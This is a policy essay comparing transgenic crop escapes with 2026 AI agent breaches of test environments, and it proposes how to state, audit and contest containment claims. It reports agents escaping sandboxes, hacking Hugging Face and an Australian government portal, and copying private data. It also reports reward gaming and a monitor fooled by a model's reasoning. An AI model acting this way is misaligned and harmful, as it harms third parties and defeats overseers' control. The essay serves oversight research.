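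Even an evaluator without authority can prompt a developer to search further. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search for the July disclosure had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR could review only the transcripts that Anthropic found and handed over, much as federal crop inspectors could test only the samples that developers gave them.

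## What the crop and AI cases share and where they differ

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI run. OpenAI found the breach in August and told the government in September, through a general email address, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The table compares this case with the others.

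| Case | Boundary | Promise | Who found the breach | Time to discovery | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican maize | The country's fields | Nobody would plant engineered maize | University researchers | Unknown | Nobody has so far |
| StarLink maize | Animal feed and industry | None in human food | The developer's survey, then campaigners | About a year for the 1999 crop | Mostly, over several years |
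| ProdiGene maize | A trial plot | Nothing would persist | Government inspectors | By the next crop | Yes |
| Creeping bentgrass | Trial fields | Nothing would persist | Scientists, then a resident | One season near Madras; two years or more in Malheur County | No |
| LibertyLink rice 601 | Trial plots | Nothing would persist | A rice buyer | Over four years after the last trial | Unclear; regulators approved the rice |
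| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Test environment | "Highly isolated" | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the source | Within five days of the break-in | Access, yes; copied data, no |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Test environment | No internet access | Anthropic | About three months for the April case | Access, yes; copied data, no |
| Australian portal | Authorised use of websites | None known | OpenAI | About two months | Unclear |
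| OpenAI's September run | A stored copy of the web | No live internet | Automatic monitor | 15 minutes | Run stopped, after a failed shutdown |
| Claude in military use | Two excluded uses | Contract terms | Nobody has shown a breach | None | A strike, no |
| LLaMA weights | Approved researchers | Research use only | Anyone who saw the torrent | At once | No |
| Anthropic's risk rating | Catastrophic harm | Risk is "low" | Nobody has reported a breach | None | A catastrophe, no |

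### Guards in the wrong place

Many of these breaches came by a route that nobody was guarding. Mexico banned planting but let in live kernels as food. Regulators in Oregon relied on distance to contain the crop, but wind carried seed across it. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but nobody checked whether they were connected.

The September run doesn't fit, because the agent got out through a gap in the filter meant to stop it. The growers who sold StarLink for food don't fit either, because the terms forbade those sales.

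This pattern is also partly true by definition, because a guard that works stops whatever reaches it, so most breaches will happen somewhere else. It is informative only if someone could have named the unguarded route in advance. That was possible in Oregon, where a working group had called escape inevitable three years before the planting. The July break-in is harder to judge. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) cites Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the package software knew about the flaw. But OpenAI did know that the package server was the only opening, which made it the obvious place to look for flaws.

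### Who could look

Outsiders found StarLink in taco shells and OpenAI's agents on public wikis, where anyone could look. But people with access to a system didn't always notice a problem. The Australian government ran the portal and apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had also missed the break-ins on their own systems. Hugging Face did notice, but it had specialists and monitoring that many victims lack.

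Regulators and developers also found several of the failures. Government inspectors spotted ProdiGene's maize, Dow found Event 32 in its own seed, and OpenAI's monitor caught the September breach. Finding a failure seems to require both access and a reason to look. Anthropic already had its April transcripts but searched them only after OpenAI's announcement.

### Limits on use in other people's hands

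StarLink and Llama both fit the idea that a limit on use fails once the product leaves the developer. Claude's military use isn't evidence either way, because no outsiders have the records. That leaves very few cases, and only one of them is a crop.

There is still good reason to expect limits to fail more often when more people have to keep them. Suppose five people handle a load of grain in turn, and each independently keeps to the limit 99% of the time. The chance that all five do so is 0.99^5, or about 95%, so about one load in twenty breaches the limit. Fewer handlers would mean fewer failures, which fits the small 1998 StarLink harvest that growers reportedly fed entirely to cattle. The same reasoning suggests that a limit on one known military customer is more workable than a limit on everyone who downloads a file.

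### What officials said first

Responses to the breaches varied, and most did not go from denying a breach to calling it harmless once denial failed. Mexico's own agencies confirmed the transgenes within months, and the strongest doubts came from scientists. The bentgrass companies cited the view that escape would matter little before they had any escape to explain. Google said nothing publicly about its model's break-ins until reporters asked, and then argued that the break-ins had done no harm.

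Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the June breach, called it "obviously unacceptable" and said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Reassurance about harm is common and usually comes with the first admission. This isn't suspicious by itself, since people who hear about a breach want to know whether it hurt them.

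### A model may react to the test

Pollen lands on a test plant whether or not anyone will examine the seed, but an AI model can learn from being judged. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic later added a monitor to its training environments and adapted the monitor to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

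This makes clean results harder to interpret. After 3,000 independent runs without a breach, the sampling formula used for maize would put the breach rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But a model might break out once in 1,000 runs when it thinks nobody is watching and once in 100,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test every time, there is a 97% chance that all 3,000 runs will be clean, and they will provide almost no information about its behaviour when it thinks nobody is watching.

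The 2026 breaches are not good examples of such concealment, because OpenAI's agents discussed their plans in their written reasoning and on a message board. People can also react to inspection, so a grower who expects a visit may tidy up the records even though the pollen behaves as before.

### Logs and fields

In 2003, tests in Japan found engineered material in maize products, and officials traced it to fields in Gisborne, New Zealand. By then farmers had harvested and cleared the fields, so nobody could test them again, according to AgScience's *All eyes (and ears) on the gene tech bill*. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep a complete record of what an agent did and search it months later, as Anthropic did with its old test runs.

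But a complete record helps only if someone reads it, and Anthropic had been reading only a sample. OpenAI was monitoring models' reasoning in many of its largest training runs, but not in the tests that led to the July break-in. Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it also wiped the agents' message board.

Crop investigators sometimes have archives too. USDA could test rice from harvests several years old because people had kept samples. The bigger difference is that AI developers hold the logs themselves.

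### Copying and switching off

A transgene usually takes several seasons to spread, while copying a model's weights may take only minutes or hours. The copy is exact, so investigators can establish that two files are identical by comparing their short checksums, without the arguments over faint bands that troubled the maize surveys. But changing a single number in a file changes its checksum, so this method doesn't identify modified copies.

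A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a crop. After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access. Nobody could do anything similar to the bentgrass. But switching off the model didn't undo everything it had done. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face, and anyone could have downloaded it before it was removed. The agents' speed also leaves less time to respond. They went from running commands on individual Hugging Face servers to administrator-level access across several clusters in about a day.

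Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies. He argues that genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things such as cell cultures, which strict laws help to control, and he warns policymakers against relying on control over the distribution of non-physical things such as model weights. The warning applies well to published weights, but his history of genetic engineering covers pauses in laboratory research and the editing of human embryos, and his distinction between physical and non-physical things fits crops poorly. Nobody could recall bentgrass even though it is physical, and a developer can shut down a hosted model in minutes even though it is only data. Whether something can multiply outside its developer's control matters more for containment than whether it is physical.

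### The missing background level

People judged engineered crops against the gene flow that already existed. Conventional hybrids had crossed with Mexican landraces for decades, so a biologist could ask whether a transgene made the effects of crossing any worse. Seed growers also accepted small shares of stray plants in certified fields.

AI agents have no accepted background rate of breaches, as there is for stray genes in crops. People attack companies all the time, but companies don't treat a certain number of successful break-ins as normal. An AI breach is therefore easier to condemn than a stray gene, but it is also harder to say how rare breaches must be for a developer's assurance to be good enough.

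### Viruses and chemical plumes

Most writers who have compared the 2026 breaches with biology chose viruses. Gold contrasts the strict rules for experiments on dangerous viruses with the lack of rules to stop AI agents from escaping. Rasmussen (2026), a virologist, retells the incidents as a series of leaks from virus laboratories in her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*. She asks why AI companies may regulate themselves when several levels of government regulate her field.

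The contrast in oversight is fair, but the comparison to infection is misleading because a virus copies itself in its new host. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out during the Irregular incidents, and OpenAI's account of the July events describes agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers, not installing copies of themselves there. The leaked LLaMA weights are closer to an infection, although people copied them.

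*Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares the breaches to industrial accidents, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the risk and was "simply downwind". Farmers whose maize grew near a neighbour's StarLink were in the same position. The comparison explains well why outsiders deserve a say, but it is less helpful about clean-up, because a chemical plume thins out as it travels, while escaped grass can reproduce and leaked weights can be copied. Mogull also describes every case as a system finding a way past its containment, which isn't true of the Irregular tests.

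Rules like those for biology would not be enough alone, since every American crop failure in the table happened under federal regulation. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* proposes a more specific model, Australia's gene technology regulator. The regulator has a single purpose, two expert committees, and biosafety committees at more than 200 accredited institutions. Local committees could be useful for AI because many of the failures were in details of a particular set-up. They would need to test the set-up as well as read the paperwork. Otherwise, they could approve a network that was described as offline but was connected to the internet.

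*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an article subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", starts from a different similarity. Its abstract describes a technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, while some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. This comparison concerns hopes and fears, so it would hold even if no crop or model had ever gone beyond its intended bounds.

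### Does the comparison only count failures?

A critic could fairly say that these cases list the disasters and leave out the uneventful trials. Paul Berg, a biochemist who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA, wrote that researchers had since worked with such DNA without any major reported incident, according to Quartz. In a review of recent evaluations run with its own sandbox tools, Anthropic also found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used faulty configurations, but none of these had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

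The objection is right that nobody can calculate how often containment fails from a table of failures. It also weakens the evidence from features the failures share. If nine in ten failed trials had an unguarded route, and nine in ten successful trials did too, the route would not help predict which trials would fail. Nobody has counted how many successful trials had one. Publicity adds another bias, because a campaigner who finds a breach announces it, while a developer may fix one quietly.

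Counting more incidents wouldn't necessarily help. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total could include many steps that fell well short of a break-in, and we can't calculate a rate from it without the number of runs.

Each failure still disproves the assurance it broke, no matter how many other trials succeeded, and shows how that assurance failed, which a list of successes could not. Some apparent successes may also be breaches that nobody has found. Berg's record covers only reported incidents, mostly from laboratories, where researchers weren't deliberately growing the organism outdoors.

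### Presence without harm

In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), the lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo stresses the difference between a hazard and a risk, and says biotechnology regulators focus on applications instead of the technology itself. On this view, a harmless gene in a field doesn't deserve the same response as a dangerous one. Vermeer similarly counts a breach as a failure of governance only if people broadly consider the outcome adverse. This approach is sensible for deciding how much to spend on a response.

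But nobody can assess the harm from a breach until someone discovers it. Australian officials didn't know about the June break-in for almost three months, so they could not investigate it. The agents had not accessed individuals' medical records, but until September only OpenAI could have checked. Google's undisclosed break-ins posed the same problem.

### Isn't this what tests are for?

Developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do. If a model can break into companies, it is much better to learn this in a test than from a customer. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. This defence works well for the April exercise, in which testers asked Mythos Preview to escape and it did, but less well for what followed, when the model posted its method online.

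The defense that the incident was a test works less well for the other cases. Developers are supposed to learn something from a test, but Anthropic didn't know about its April break-in until July, and the victims had not agreed to take part. Field trials are also tests, but that didn't reassure exporters when rice from a finished trial turned up in their shipments.

Some breaches came from tests of hacking skill, but the Australian and September breaches came from research tasks. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the Australian incidents happened during both training and evaluation. Developers train models on ordinary tasks like these because customers will want the same work, so a breach during one of them is a warning about the product as well as the test.

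## How to state and test a claim that an AI system stayed within bounds

Suppose a developer writes, "The model is confined to its test environment." Nobody can test this sentence, because it doesn't identify the model or the environment, and "is confined" could describe either the design or what happened. A testable version, with invented details, might read:

> Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, a session of model version 4.1 in test environment B had less than a 12 in a million chance of connecting, directly or through another machine, to anything outside the environment and its package server. Equipment that the model cannot alter logged all network traffic. A monitor searched every log; it had previously caught 100 of 200 planted breaches. The company will withdraw this claim if anyone confirms that two sessions made such a connection.

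### What each part has to settle

The boundary covers connections made through another machine because OpenAI's agents got out in July through a package server they were allowed to use. A log of the agents' own connections might have shown only permitted traffic.

A claim also has to list the channels it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. The filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, the claim that the filters were running could have been true for customers' chats even though it was false for "the model".

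Stating the period a claim covers is easy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its period as 16 February to 16 March, so readers know that it doesn't cover a model or a network change from April.

Session counts can be hard to interpret. Anthropic describes its break-ins during Irregular's tests as four incidents in seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A million one-minute sessions would give a model far less opportunity to break out than a million runs of that length, so the developer should state how long its sessions were.

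The tolerated rate is a choice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that a developer can claim with little confidence that there is no risk, or with more confidence that the risk is below some number. The number is more useful to a customer or regulator because they can object to it.

### A million sessions without a breach

Suppose the company later sells the agent to 200 customers, each with its own copy of environment B, and makes the same claim about their sessions. In three months they run a million sessions, and nobody finds a breach. By the formula used for the maize surveys, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is about

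3 / (sensitivity × number of independent observations)

| What counts as one observation | Sensitivity | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A session (1,000,000) | 100% | 3 per million |
| A session | 50% | 6 per million |
| A session | 27% | 11 per million |
| A customer (200) | 100% | 1.5% of customers |
| A customer | 50% | 3% of customers |
| A customer | 27% | 5.5% of customers |

The limits per session are calculated as if each session were a separate chance of a breach. But breaches may cluster by customer, for example if one customer connected its copy of the environment to the internet by mistake. A single partner had built all the environments in which Anthropic's four incidents happened. If breaches depend entirely on the customer, the company has in effect 200 observations instead of a million, and with a sensitivity of one half it can only say that fewer than about 3% of customers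 have the problem. Three percent would be six customers, running about 30,000 of the million sessions. Another million sessions from the same 200 customers would not lower the limit.

The 3% figure assumes that the monitor misses either all of a customer's breaches or none of them, which is plausible if the breaches have the same cause. If the monitor instead had an independent chance of catching each breach, it would miss ten in a row about once in a thousand times, and the limit would be close to 1.5% again.

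Sensitivity is also an estimate. If the company had planted only 20 breaches and caught 10, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 27% to 73%. At 27% sensitivity, a million clean sessions would give a limit of 11 per million, just under the tolerated 12, and one confirmed breach would raise it to 17. Catching 100 out of 200 narrows the interval to about 43% to 57%. At 43%, the limit is 7 per million with no confirmed breaches, 11 with one and 15 with two, so the invented claim allows one confirmed breach but not two. Without the extra planted breaches, the company would need nearly 1.6 million clean sessions to lower the limit to 7 per million.

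These limits apply to the underlying breach rate, which determines how many breaches to expect in the next million sessions. A claim about past sessions alone can be a little tighter. If there had been five breaches, a monitor that catches each one half the time would have missed all five only 3% of the time, so there were probably no more than four.

### When real breaches don't look like planted ones

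All of this assumes the monitor catches real breaches as often as planted ones. If real breaches are better hidden, catching 100 of 200 planted ones does not show how many real ones it would catch. If it caught only 1% of real breaches, the upper limit would be 300 per million, and if it caught none, there would be no upper limit. The company would see the same clean record in either case, and planting more breaches of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

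This can happen even if a model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic ran three of its incidents through a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal evidence in any of the incidents. A tester planting a breach could easily leave out this kind of reasoning.

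The monitor would have caught the other two incidents, but catching two out of three is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%. Removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss one of those two, which it caught only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning should have caught all three, but it would also raise more false alarms.

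A developer can make planted breaches more realistic by replaying real incidents or by asking a separate team to design breaches that the monitor will miss. But breaches modelled on the incidents of summer 2026 are a good test only of whether the monitor catches similar ones, so the developer should describe the kinds it planted.

### Safety cases and defeaters

The invented claim depends on several things being true at once. Engineers often set out such an argument, with the evidence for each part, in a safety case like the one OpenAI had for its September run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A doubt that would undermine part of the argument is called a defeater. A safety case for the invented claim might start like this:

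| What has to be true | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company has logs of every session | A separate count from billing records | Some sessions are missing from the logs |
| All traffic passes through the logging equipment | Attempts to reach an outside web page from each environment | There is a route around the equipment |
| The monitor catches about half of breaches | 200 planted breaches | Real breaches look different |
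| Staff judge alarms correctly | A second team scores the same alarms | Both teams believe the model's excuses |
| Every session used version 4.1 | Checksums of the model's files | Someone changed the model's tools without recording it |

A gap in the records is a realistic defeater, as Anthropic learned when its first search missed the January break-in.

Small doubts about each part of a safety argument add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks and finds that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each part. With 95% in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. This assumes the parts are independent and all necessary, so an argument with two separate lines of support for the same claim could give higher confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also found such probabilities hard to estimate,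 though trying to estimate them can improve the safety case.

Outsiders can find defeaters that a developer missed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation, and cited tests as evidence that Gemini did not have both.

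The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", specified whether the system included tools and memory, or stated how long the argument would hold. DeepMind also had not described what observation would invalidate the argument, even though developers were working to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked. The claim "confined to its test environment" has similar gaps.

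The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. This is a strong counterexample because it shows that one change accepted under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because they had set the threshold for severe harm at losses of more than $1 billion.

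The reviewers assessed the argument as if it were meant to support a decision to deploy the model, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it that way. They praised it as unusually explicit, and they could criticise it in such detail only because DeepMind had published it.

Feakins and colleagues make the broader objection that AI safety cases mostly argue from tests around the time of release, whereas aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because none crashed in testing. Engineers call a safety case written only to confirm a decision "paper safety". For containment, this objection applies mainly to forecasts. Logs are the right evidence for whether a model got out last quarter, but whether one will get out next quarter also depends on how engineers build and maintain the environment.

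A safety case may be well written even though nobody understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this is more likely now that developers work under time pressure and use AI to write documents. They propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the argument, predict what would happen and revise the argument when something changes. They designed such tests but had not yet tried them on anyone. They also point out that customers could use a developer's safety case for a model to argue that their own product is safe, but developers don't currently provide one.

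### How to contest a claim

The crop and AI cases suggest this procedure for someone who doubts a claim:

1. Split the strong claims from the weak ones, so that a detection can survive the failure of a bolder claim published with it, as Quist and Chapela's deserved to.
2. Retest the same records, or at least the same places, before relying on new ones, as Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues did when they returned to villages that had tested positive.
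3. Agree in advance what counts as a breach, because Genetic ID scored visible bands as "not detected" until its customer explained that each sample came from a single plant.
4. Keep the logs for later study, as the maize researchers did by storing 9,000 leaves from each village, which others could test again, unlike seed that a laboratory has ground up.
5. Give challengers reference material, such as known breaches and known clean sessions, since Riceland lost months partly because nobody had given it a sample of Bayer's rice.
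6. Publish the disagreement, as METR did in May, when it released its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report with an appendix on the differences.

For an AI breach, the first step might be to separate the claim that the model connected to an outside machine from the claim that it was trying to escape. Investigators can use network logs to settle whether it connected, but its intentions may remain in dispute for months.

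Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts is an example of retesting. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. The incidents were also not blind positives, because Anthropic already knew about them. METR's independent investigation should be a better check, since its initial eight-week agreement also lets it examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

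*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows the value of setting scoring rules in advance. It describes a monitor that checks a working AI assistant for plausible-looking failures. The monitor raised no alarms in 12 days, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, was undefined, and the rules did not allow anyone to report a figure. Without those rules, the developers could have advertised 12 days without a false alarm. Over the same period, code reviews found faults that could have caused silent failures, including one that would have led the assistant to cite deleted notes.

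A challenger can also write a counter-case, an argument that the safety case is inadequate. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument wrote three, arguing that tests of behaviour cannot show that an ability is absent, that human oversight may not keep up with an AI's speed and volume of output, and that testing a product is no substitute for checking the organisation behind it. Feakins and colleagues note that industry authorities such as Britain's defence ministry have rejected a related idea, the "risk case". But risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, while a counter-case can be used alongside one.

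### Who has to prove what

When a result is near the claimed limit, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity is exactly one half. After two confirmed breaches in a million sessions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the breach rate is 12.6 per million, so the company can no longer show that the rate is below 12. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 12, a challenger would need 11 confirmed breaches. With two to ten, neither side can prove its case.

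The developer should bear the burden of proof, because it chose the wording of the claim and holds the logs. It only has to show that the system rarely exceeds its bounds, which it can do with enough sessions and a well-tested monitor. The developer may object that nobody can prove a negative, but showing that the rate is low doesn't require that.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that under current safety frameworks, the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. The question of which risks society should tolerate is therefore "answered by the party whose conduct is in question". The invented claim has the same problem, because a company that has already seen its results can choose a tolerated rate that it meets. A regulator or customer should set the rate, or the company should at least publish it before the period starts.

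Anyone who disputes such a claim should have to give the developer something to check, such as a time, an address or an account name, but shouldn't have to show harm or explain how the model got out. In July, Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in detail but did not know whose model was responsible. If OpenAI had required it to identify the model first, the investigation might have stalled.

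The developer also needs less evidence to start an investigation than to withdraw a claim. An unexplained connection should be enough to justify investigating, even if most such connections turn out to be harmless.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose six of the million sessions contain real breaches and the monitor catches three of them, but it also gives a false alarm in one session out of 1,000. Staff then have about 1,000 alarms to investigate, and only one in 334 is real. At 20 minutes each, the investigations would take one person about two months of full-time work. People who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

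The burden can also lead a developer to turn a safeguard off. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity tests without its cyberattack filters, because the tests instruct the model to attack something, which sets off too many alarms. The filters were therefore missing from the tests in which Claude attacked real companies.

Automatic filtering can shorten the list of transcripts that people must review. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's filters leave about 50 flagged transcripts a week for human review, though the monitoring doesn't cover all of its agents' work. That number is manageable, but each filter can also discard a real breach. The company should plant test breaches before the first filter and count how many reach a human reviewer.

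A developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm could automatically pause one session for a few minutes, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Stopping all training is much more disruptive and should require a person to review the evidence first, unless the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

### What should follow a refutation

If nobody knows the cause of a breach, the developer should pause the activity. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, as soon as it found transcripts that suggested internet access. Waiting for confirmation would have meant continuing the tests on machines that might have been online. Anthropic later resumed the tests with new safeguards. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

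Once the developer understands the cause, it can make a narrower claim if separate evidence still supports what remains of the original. In the invented example, the company might exclude customers with a particular network setting. But if it repairs the environment, earlier clean sessions are mainly evidence about the old set-up, so it has to start counting clean sessions again. It should also keep the old claim online next to the new one. Otherwise it could add an exception after every breach and appear never to have been wrong.

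Sometimes the developer should withdraw a claim altogether, including a claim about why a model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Researchers later edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then acknowledged that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

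The developer should decide, before any breach happens, which response will apply. After a breach, it will have a product to protect and may be tempted to redefine the boundary so that the breach no longer counts.

### Security, privacy and cost

Developers have a good security reason to keep some details private. If a company published its planted breaches, an attacker could learn what the monitor looks for, and a future model might learn it in training. The company could instead publish how many breaches it planted and how many the monitor caught, then release the breaches themselves once it stops using them. For evidence that must stay secret, the reviewers of DeepMind's argument recommend that developers disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

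Secrecy makes it harder to know what an auditor has checked. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot confirm that the system an auditor tested is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete. Makers of operating systems address a similar problem by publishing a checksum for each component. An AI developer could publish a checksum of each day's logs without publishing the logs. An auditor who saw the logs a year later could then confirm that nobody had altered them, although a checksum can't show that the developer logged everything.

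Session logs may contain customers' private text. To check a network boundary, an auditor usually needs only the time and destination of each connection. The auditor could run an agreed search on the developer's computers and take away only the counts. The developer could delete the text early and keep the connection records longer. Those records wouldn't be enough to explain why a model did something, because researchers need the model's written reasoning for that. Anthropic initially planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript from its incidents, to protect the organisations involved.

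The strongest objection to using the full procedure every time is the time it takes. The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months, or four person-months, for one round of criticism of a published argument, with no logs to search. The reviewers thought closer contact with DeepMind could have saved time, because they could have rejected the argument early and asked for the missing information. Developers under commercial pressure are unlikely to wait three months before every release, so a full review makes most sense for systems that could do severe or irreversible harm.

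Some checks are easy enough to do every time. For example, a tester could try to load an outside web page from each of the 200 customers' environments, which would take very little work and require no access to private logs.
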